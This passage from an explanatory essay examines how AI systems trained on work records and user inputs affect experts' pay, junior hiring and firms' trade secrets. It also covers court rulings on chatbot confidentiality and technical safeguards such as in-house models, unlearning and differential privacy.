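A later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba raises doubts about how much problem-solving skill such assistants pass on. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba gave a randomly chosen group of agents an assistant trained partly on its service chats. With the assistant, weaker agents got better customer ratings, but on average their customers were no less likely to come back within three days with the same problem. The weaker agents may have learned to reply quickly and politely without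 getting much better at solving customers' problems. The best agents got worse on both measures, apparently because using the assistant disrupted their routine of handling several chats at once.

### Why automation raises some experts' pay and lowers others'

Neither experiment measured the effect on agents' pay. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) give an account of earlier automation that predicts the effect on pay will depend on which parts of a job the machine takes over.

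Most jobs combine easy and hard tasks. One of the manufacturer's technicians might diagnose faults, fit new bearings and fill in work orders. If software takes over the work orders, she spends more of her time on diagnosis, which few people can do well. The job now demands more skill, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If software takes over the diagnosis instead, she is left with fitting bearings and filling in work orders. Many more people can do that, so employment rises and pay falls.

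Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of office jobs that involved a lot of routine work when computers arrived. The pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | What computers mostly took over | Pay, 1980 to 2018 | Number of workers, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | The easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (down 32%) |
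| Stock and inventory clerks | The harder tasks, such as working out prices and checking goods against specifications | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (up 175%) |

Accounting clerks were left with problems that take training to solve, while inventory clerks were left with counting and stacking. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They measured how much expertise a task requires by looking at the words in its description, to avoid relying on anyone's opinion. Words that are rare in ordinary English but common in a particular field, such as plumbing or ornithology, indicate expertise.

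They acknowledge that there may also be fewer accounting clerks because each clerk can now do more, while businesses' need for bookkeeping has not grown as much. Their account also assumes that the same person must still do all the tasks that remain. That was a fair description of office work in the 1980s, but a manufacturer could now use AI to split a technician's job in two, with one specialist diagnosing faults at ten plants and lower-paid staff fitting the parts.

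The support assistant helped with diagnosis, the hard part of an agent's job, so on this account it should eventually lead to more agents on lower pay. A model that only drafted the notes after each call would lead to fewer agents on higher pay. A firm's most valuable experts are therefore at risk mainly from models that learn to do what only those experts can do, and records of their decisions are good training data for such models.

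### Fewer jobs for beginners

Payroll records show a different pattern so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million American workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew.

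Firms cut back mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Basic pay hardly changed with exposure to AI, though the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, which people gain through years of practice. To test this, they scored occupations on both kinds, measuring textbook knowledge mainly by the education a job requires and tacit knowledge mainly by experience and on-the-job training. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. When the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, only the pattern for older workers remained statistically significant. The evidence that experience has kept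 its value is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI has reduced the value of textbook knowledge.

Other findings make it less certain that AI caused the shortfall at all.

- Allowing for education roughly halves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. It could also mean that AI hurts them because it knows what they studied.
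- Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that much of the link between AI and junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to reproduce this with the ADP data and still found an effect of AI.
- Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT.
- In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points and could have been chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP data for a similar period.

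However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so the rise in rates is a less convincing explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

The support assistant helped beginners most, but a firm whose beginners work faster may need fewer of them, which could explain why beginners are losing out. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond calculated that the software company could have answered the same number of questions with 12% fewer hours of work. The two kinds of AI also differ in their training data. A general chatbot is trained on textbooks and so competes with graduates who have studied them, whereas the support assistant was trained on experienced agents'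 chats and so made their experience less rare. If many more firms train models on experienced workers' records, those workers could lose the protection they seem to have now.

### What AI companies pay experts

AI companies also buy expertise by the hour. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), about 30,000 professionals, including lawyers, doctors and cooks, were training models through Mercor in early 2026, often for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A typical job is to judge how well a model has written a financial memo or legal brief. Fortune (2026) found advertised rates of $10 an hour for bilingual experts and up to $150 for finance experts. Mercor put the average at $86 and said it paid out about $2 million a day.

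If Mercor divided that money equally among 30,000 people, each would get about $67 a day, less than an hour's pay at the average rate. For most of them this must be a side job or short-term work. It is a poor replacement for a career, though Mercor alone pays out more than $700 million a year. Its competitors include Surge AI, which investors valued at $25 billion in 2025.

These rates don't show that expertise in general is becoming more valuable, just as rising licence fees don't show that databases in general are. A bank analyst who accepts $150 an hour is paid enough to give up an evening, but the rate doesn't account for the effect the finished model may have on other analysts' salaries. She can't protect those salaries by refusing, because somebody else will take the job.

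Her own work may not last long either. Once a model gets all her test cases right, the AI company needs someone who can write cases the model still gets wrong. Autor and Thompson's account would predict higher pay for these trainers and less work for the others, because the model has taken over the easier part of the training work.

Some of what the experts know comes from firms that would not have sold it. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said at a conference in October 2025 that AI companies were turning to former senior employees of banks, consultancies and law firms instead of signing expensive contracts for those firms' data (Zeff (2025), in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*).

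The obvious dispute is over which knowledge belongs to the expert and which belongs to her former employer. Few people would object if a retired reliability engineer taught a model to check the alignment before ordering a bearing, while the manufacturer she worked for would certainly object if she uploaded its playbook. But she might also write a test case about a dryer that ran hot after a belt change, taking the symptoms and cause from a repair she remembers. She would have copied no document, yet the case would contain much of what made the manufacturer's failure records valuable. She and the AI company may both have no way of knowing this.

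### Workers who keep their knowledge to themselves

Around 1900, the American engineer Frederick Taylor complained that factory workers deliberately worked slowly to keep managers from finding out how fast a job could be done. Employees who expect a model to learn from them have a similar reason to hold back.

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested how workers respond to learning that employers can train AI systems on records of their work. They showed 1,039 American workers a short video about what AI can do at work, and a randomly chosen group saw a version that included this information. That group became more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or avoid documenting their work. Among people with useful work information in private messages or their personal AI prompt history, those who had seen the added information were about 6% less willing to share any of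 it with their employer. They were also 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on recording individuals' work.

The effects are modest, and the experiment measured what people said they would do, without requiring them to do it. One question came closer to real behaviour, because many participants earn money by answering online surveys. Those who had seen the extra material wanted more pay for a later survey that would train an AI to answer surveys.

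Cullen and colleagues explain the reluctance with a model of wage bargaining over two years. In a simplified version, an engineer produces 10 a year, and she and the manufacturer split equally what her employment adds. Without her, the post would produce nothing, so she earns 5 in the first year. If the manufacturer trains an AI on that year's records and the AI could produce 4 without her, her employment adds only 6 in the second year. She then earns 3, although she works as well as before.

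If she sees this coming and can hide half of what she knows in the first year, the AI will be half as good and she will earn 4 in the second year instead of 3. But the manufacturer expects her to do this and offers her less from the start.

| | Her pay over two years | The manufacturer's profit over two years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| AI, and she doesn't know that it learns from her | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
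| AI, and she hides half of what she knows in the first year | 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 | 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 |

Both sides end up worse off than if the AI didn't exist. The manufacturer would do better if it promised not to train on its engineers' records and they believed the promise.

In the group that had seen the extra material, 70% told Cullen and colleagues that they favoured a right for each worker to sell her own data. This works badly in the model because one engineer's records are worth little once the manufacturer has a similar colleague's, as with the two users in *Too Much Data*. Both engineers also still face a pay cut in the second year. Workers in the model do better if they own the records jointly and can refuse as a group.

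For now, few American workers have a say over the data their employers collect on them. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which about 90% of American firms said they monitored their staff in some way. Three quarters collected data by doing so, and nine in ten of those did not let workers opt out. Some unions have demanded limits on how employers use such data.

Employees can also hide what they learn from using AI. Harvard Business Review's *Why Employees Aren’t Transparent About Their AI Usage* (2026) says that staff, who once mainly hid problems, now hide solutions, such as a new method that cuts a three-hour task to 20 minutes. An engineer who develops such a method in her personal chatbot account may keep it from her manager, but not from the company that runs the chatbot.

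### How much of this comes from user inputs

The strongest evidence of lost advantage comes from the support agents, where a model's supplier used records to improve one employer's service. No study described here has traced a fall in pay or hiring to what people typed into a general chatbot.

The timing of the shortfall in young people's jobs also suggests that training on user inputs isn't the main cause. By the same measure, the shortfall had already reached 15% in July 2025, a month before Anthropic announced that it would start training on ordinary consumer chats. But OpenAI had been able to train on such chats since at least early 2023, so the timing doesn't rule out some effect.

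The losses have fallen on beginners, who mostly know what is in the textbooks. If models were getting much of their skill from users' corrections, experienced workers would have the most to lose, since they are the ones who know enough to correct a model. Public text and better training methods explain beginners' losses more easily. However, experienced workers' pay might take longer to adjust, because employers rarely cut current employees' salaries.

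Hired experts probably teach AI models more of the professional skills that textbooks don't cover than users do. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, reports that most of the recent improvements came from new training methods that use small datasets made to order by experts in fields such as programming and finance. AI companies would have little reason to pay for these datasets if models already learned the same things from users' prompts for free. But as with Google's bid for Spirit's records, the companies may be paying partly because contracts keep business customers' prompts out of training. User inputs would matter much more if those contracts changed.

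Nobody outside the AI companies can calculate what share of a model's skill comes from each source of data. The companies don't publish the share that comes from users, and *Feeding the machine* notes that there are no good statistics on what they spend on expert data. Programming is the field where user inputs are most likely to play more than a small role, though even Cursor's measured gains were small.

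The manufacturer's senior engineers therefore now have more to fear from their employer's records, and from former colleagues who work for Mercor, than from their prompts. That could change if AI companies learn to make better use of users' corrections. An early sign would be lower pay offers for experienced job-changers in trades where veterans use chatbots heavily and AI companies hire few experts.

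## What law and technical safeguards can keep private

If a retired engineer uploads the manufacturer's playbook while working for Mercor, the manufacturer has a fairly clear claim that she took a trade secret. Its position is weaker if its own staff sent the playbook to an AI company in their prompts.

According to Dinneen and Vagle, American law treats information as a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe With AI* (2026) adds that the owner doesn't need to register a secret and that protection can last indefinitely, though rivals may reverse-engineer it or discover it independently.

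### Secrets in a consumer account

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) identifies *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc* as the first decision on whether a trade secret remains one after it is typed into a chatbot. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case in January 2026. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, said OpenAI had turned methods she developed in ChatGPT into its own products. The court dismissed her claim because she had shared the methods with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential, so they weren't trade secrets. It made no difference that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, or that she thought the terms were unfair.

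The case is a weak guide for businesses because Trinidad hadn't claimed to have taken any secrecy measures. A manufacturer with strict rules, whose engineer broke them once on her personal account, would have a better argument. If the manufacturer lost, though, the legal damage could exceed the commercial damage, because a competitor that later stole the playbook from a filing cabinet could argue that it was no longer secret, even if no model had learned any of it.

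Most other rulings on chatbots concern what people can withhold from their opponents in court. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read roughly 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and pass them to third parties. The policy he cited dates from February 2025, when Anthropic still promised not to train on most consumer chats. Under his reasoning, even users who opt out of training may therefore have no confidentiality.

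Other judges have been more lenient. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* describes a Michigan ruling that protected a litigant's AI-generated material because AI programs are "tools, not persons". In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed that using AI doesn't end all expectation of privacy, any more than having a Gmail account does. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call Rakoff's ruling flawed.

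These lenient rulings help the manufacturer less than they seem to, because they apply a rule that protects people's preparations for a lawsuit. People usually lose that protection only if they make it likely that an opponent will see the material. Trade secret protection is easier to lose, since telling the secret to anyone who has no duty of confidence can end it.

An English tribunal went further than the American courts. According to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, Judge Fiona Lindsley said that putting client documents into ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain", and that closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot avoid this. She was wrong about ChatGPT, because other people can't look up a user's chats. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes that the tribunal also mislabelled ChatGPT as "open-source". If courts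 applied Lindsley's remark to trade secrets, a single prompt containing a secret could end its protection.

### Secrets in a business account

None of these rulings decides whether a business contract with an AI company is enough to preserve a trade secret's legal protection, which IPWatchdog called an open question in April 2026. It thinks a firm would have a good argument, because a contract that bans training on the firm's data or disclosing it works much like a confidentiality agreement with a consultant. But it doubts the contract alone would be enough. A court would probably also ask which employees could use the system, what the firm let them enter, and whether it had trained them.

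*Morgan v. V2X* gives some idea of what a cautious judge would accept. Judge Dominguez Braswell allowed the parties to put confidential material into an AI system only if a contract bars the provider from training on it, restricts disclosure to third parties, and gives the user the right to have it deleted. She acknowledged that this rules out most cheap or free tools.

A business account may not be enough when the secrets belong to somebody else. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports a ruling of 2 December against Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb had accused of infringing its trademark. Tillman kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and let OpenAI's Codex read them through what he said was at least a Business-level account. He argued that he hadn't uploaded anything, but the judge held that giving the program access amounted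 to submitting the files. A court order allowed that only after Tillman had certified in writing that safeguards were in place. One was that he could delete the material from the AI tool, and he admitted he couldn't vouch for the provider's backups.

The ruling interprets one order's wording, and either side could still object to it. But manufacturers also hold drawings and prices that suppliers gave them under confidentiality agreements. If an engineer lets an AI agent search the whole project folder, she might break those agreements without pasting anything into a prompt.

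### Saying what the secret is

To sue an AI company, the manufacturer would have to identify the secret it had lost. Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly February 2026* (2026) describes a case in which the food distributor Sysco failed to do this. Sysco listed broad categories such as financial, operations and customer information, which an appeals court said suggested "that nearly Sysco's entire business is a trade secret". In another case, quoted in JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, a company described only what its software did, and the court compared this to reporting a stolen apple pie recipe "but never identifying the secret recipe itself".

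"Our way of diagnosing dryers" would fail for the same reason. The manufacturer would do better with a claim such as "a bearing that exceeds 80°C within a week of a belt change will fail within three weeks unless somebody realigns it". But much of the manufacturer's advantage may lie in judgements scattered across 5,000 corrections, with no single rule it could show a court. Dinneen and Vagle note that the law can protect a compilation of public facts, but only if the compilation's value comes from its secrecy. They suspect that most of what AI companies could learn is general knowledge that is valuable because a firm applies it well.

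Some know-how is easier to define. Brown notes that a firm's system for classifying faults, causes and repairs can reflect years of experience, and a court can at least examine that system if it is written down. Ropes & Gray thinks a carefully developed library of prompts could also qualify for legal protection.

AI may also make it harder to pass the second test. IPWatchdog knew of no decision on whether a secret is "readily ascertainable" if a chatbot can work it out from public sources, but expected courts to treat chatbots like other ways of finding public information. If they do, a secret that a chatbot can work out would lose its legal protection as well as its commercial value. If any chatbot could derive the bearing rule from published manuals, the manufacturer might have no trade-secret claim even against a rival that stole the rule.

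Proving that an AI company used a secret would be harder still. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses xAI's suit against OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees allegedly took. A judge dismissed the suit because xAI hadn't connected OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft, so the court never had to consider how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used the secrets.

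Even a manufacturer that won its case might not get its secret back. A court can order a company to delete a file, but Dinneen and Vagle think a judge is unlikely to order it to delete an entire model just because one secret was used in training. The judge might make the AI company pay royalties instead. These would cover some of the manufacturer's loss, but its competitors would go on using the model.

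### Why competition law rarely helps

Dinneen and Vagle argue that American competition law would usually allow a dominant AI company to refuse to serve the manufacturer unless the manufacturer agreed to training on its inputs, and then to use what it learned to sell maintenance services.

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, stops companies from shutting out rivals but doesn't stop them from demanding tough terms from customers. The demand for data would violate the Act only if it helped the AI company keep other AI companies out, for instance through exclusive contracts. If the company later started selling maintenance, it would add a competitor to that market, which is generally consistent with the aims of antitrust law. The manufacturer would have a plausible claim only if the AI company came dangerously close to monopolising maintenance. California's unfair-competition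 law can apply to misconduct at an earlier stage, but its remedies are weak.

European law also forbids dominant companies from exploiting the businesses that depend on them. Regulators could therefore object when Amazon allegedly used sellers' private data to guide its own retail decisions while competing with those sellers. Amazon promised to stop, and the EU later turned that promise into a general rule for the largest online platforms in its Digital Markets Act.

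Dinneen and Vagle doubt that this will help AI companies' customers. The European Commission had left AI services off the Act's list, investigations take years, and companies often only partly keep their promises. Amazon's case was also easier to investigate, since officials could ask who had looked at a sales database, whereas what a model has learned and stored in its weights leaves no such record.

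### New duties for AI companies

Dinneen and Vagle suggest several new rules. AI companies would need express consent to use what they learn from a customer's usage, much as American phone companies need it to use information about customers' calls for marketing. Outside auditors would check the training data. Courts could award fixed damages for each violation, so customers wouldn't have to prove how much they had lost. Customers could also compare their negotiated data terms without breaking competition law. AI companies have tended to offer better terms once customers find out what others got.

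Audits would make the damages a much stronger deterrent. Suppose misusing a customer's data is worth $1 million to an AI company, and there is a 5% chance that the customer finds out and wins. Leaving aside the harm to its reputation, the company would expect to profit unless damages exceeded $20 million. If audits raised the chance to 50%, damages of just over $2 million would be enough to deter it. A claim capped at a year's fees of $60,000, as in the earlier example, wouldn't deter it even if the customer was certain to win.

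The main objection, which Dinneen and Vagle raise themselves, is that strict rules could stifle useful innovation. If an AI company can maintain factories better and more cheaply than existing firms, customers gain when it takes those firms' business. Jones and Tonetti's estimates also suggest that society can lose a lot when firms hoard data.

This is a good argument against barring AI companies from their customers' markets. It is a weaker argument against a consent rule, because an AI company could still learn the maintenance business from manuals, hired experts and customers who agreed to share. The bigger problem with a consent rule is that customers who can't do without the model will consent.

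### Keeping the work in-house

The manufacturer can avoid many of these legal questions by running an open-weight model on its own machines, so that its inputs never reach an AI company. This is expensive. Qwen3-235B, the model Bridgewater trained, has 235 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 235 gigabytes, so the manufacturer needs at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and three would leave only 5 gigabytes for processing the engineers' questions. The manufacturer also has to pay for the chips when nobody is using them, and for staff to maintain the system.

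It also has to accept a model that is some months behind the best ones. If the engineers find that frustrating, they may go back to their personal accounts. IPWatchdog warns that total bans on AI have this effect, and a poor in-house system could too.

The manufacturer could instead rent machines in its own cloud account, which would cost less at the start, and tune a model there on its own corrections. It would have to trust the cloud company, which controls the hardware, and it would need good labels and people who know how to train models, as Bridgewater did. It would also have to guard the tuned weights, because a departing employee could copy them and take away, in one file, judgement that used to be spread among twenty engineers.

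### Hiding the content or the sender

Encryption protects a prompt in transit and in storage, but an ordinary model can only process the prompt as readable text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing lets customers hold the keys to stored conversations, but each new prompt must still be unencrypted for the model to process it. According to Axios, OpenAI designed the system for eligible business and developer customers, so it does not cover an engineer using her own ChatGPT subscription.

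Some chips can process readable text in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't inspect, though the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Programs can also compute directly on encrypted data, but this takes so much extra computation that it is impractical for large models.

Another approach is "unlinkable inference", which Dinneen and Vagle mention as an emerging option. It hides which customer sent a request and which requests belong together. An AI company would then struggle to piece together information about the manufacturer from hundreds of employees' prompts. But a prompt that names the plant still identifies the sender, and a model can learn the alignment rule just as well from an anonymous correction.

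Unlinkable requests also make misuse harder to detect, because a monitor that can't connect a user's requests will miss an attack spread across many of them.

### Removing knowledge from a model

The surest way to remove a secret from a model is to retrain it without the secret, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model. Unlearning methods try to do this more cheaply by adjusting the weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. Dinneen and Vagle report some progress but say unlearning is still far harder than deleting a database entry.

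The developer also has to know what to remove, which is clear for a supplier's confidential price but not for the alignment rule. If 30 factories taught the model that rule, removing one factory's corrections would change almost nothing. Removing the rule itself would make the model worse for the other 29, which may have been happy to share it.

### What differential privacy hides

Differential privacy works earlier, by limiting how much any one record can affect the model during training. A training method M provides it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

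Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One record can therefore make a result at most e^ε times as likely, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so if a model trained without a particular work order had a 1% chance of producing that order's fault code, adding the order to the training data could raise the chance to at most about 1.1%.

Developers do this by limiting how much each record can change the weights and adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, where the manufacturer's records are most useful.

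The guarantee weakens when many records contain the same secret. Replacing one record can change a result's probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so replacing k records that share the secret can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε).

| Related records | Level of protection if each record has ε = 0.1 | How many times likelier a result could become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 |
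| 100 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | About 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |

No probability can exceed 100%, so the limit in the last row guarantees essentially nothing. A manufacturer with 10,000 records that all reflect the same diagnostic method gets almost no guarantee that the method will stay hidden. These figures are upper limits, so the real leak could be much smaller.

A developer could instead treat everything from one firm as a single record. That would protect what is specific to the manufacturer, but the model would learn very little from any one firm. It would also still learn what many firms have in common.

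Suppose 10,000 plants report whether checking the alignment cured a hot bearing, and 8,000 say it did. To protect each plant's answer at ε = 0.1, the developer can add random noise to the total, typically shifting it by about 14. The published figure might be 8,014, which is still 80%. Everyone who sees it learns to check the alignment, without being able to tell what the manufacturer answered. Differential privacy is designed to let people learn general facts like this without exposing individuals.

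### How much protection is worth paying for

Even a perfect safeguard blocks only the losses that start with the manufacturer's own data. In the earlier illustration, the manufacturer's knowledge was worth $55 million when that knowledge lost exclusivity at a rate of 0.30 a year. Suppose leaks and training on the manufacturer's own inputs account for 0.05 of that rate, while manuals, hired experts and other firms' inputs account for 0.25. Blocking all the leaks and training would raise the value to about $57 million. At the same 10% discount rate, that gain of about $2 million is equivalent to roughly $200,000 a year.

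If the shares were reversed, the same safeguards would raise the value to $80 million, a gain worth $2.5 million a year. An in-house system that cost $1 million a year more than a hosted one would then be well worth the extra money, though it would not be in the first case.
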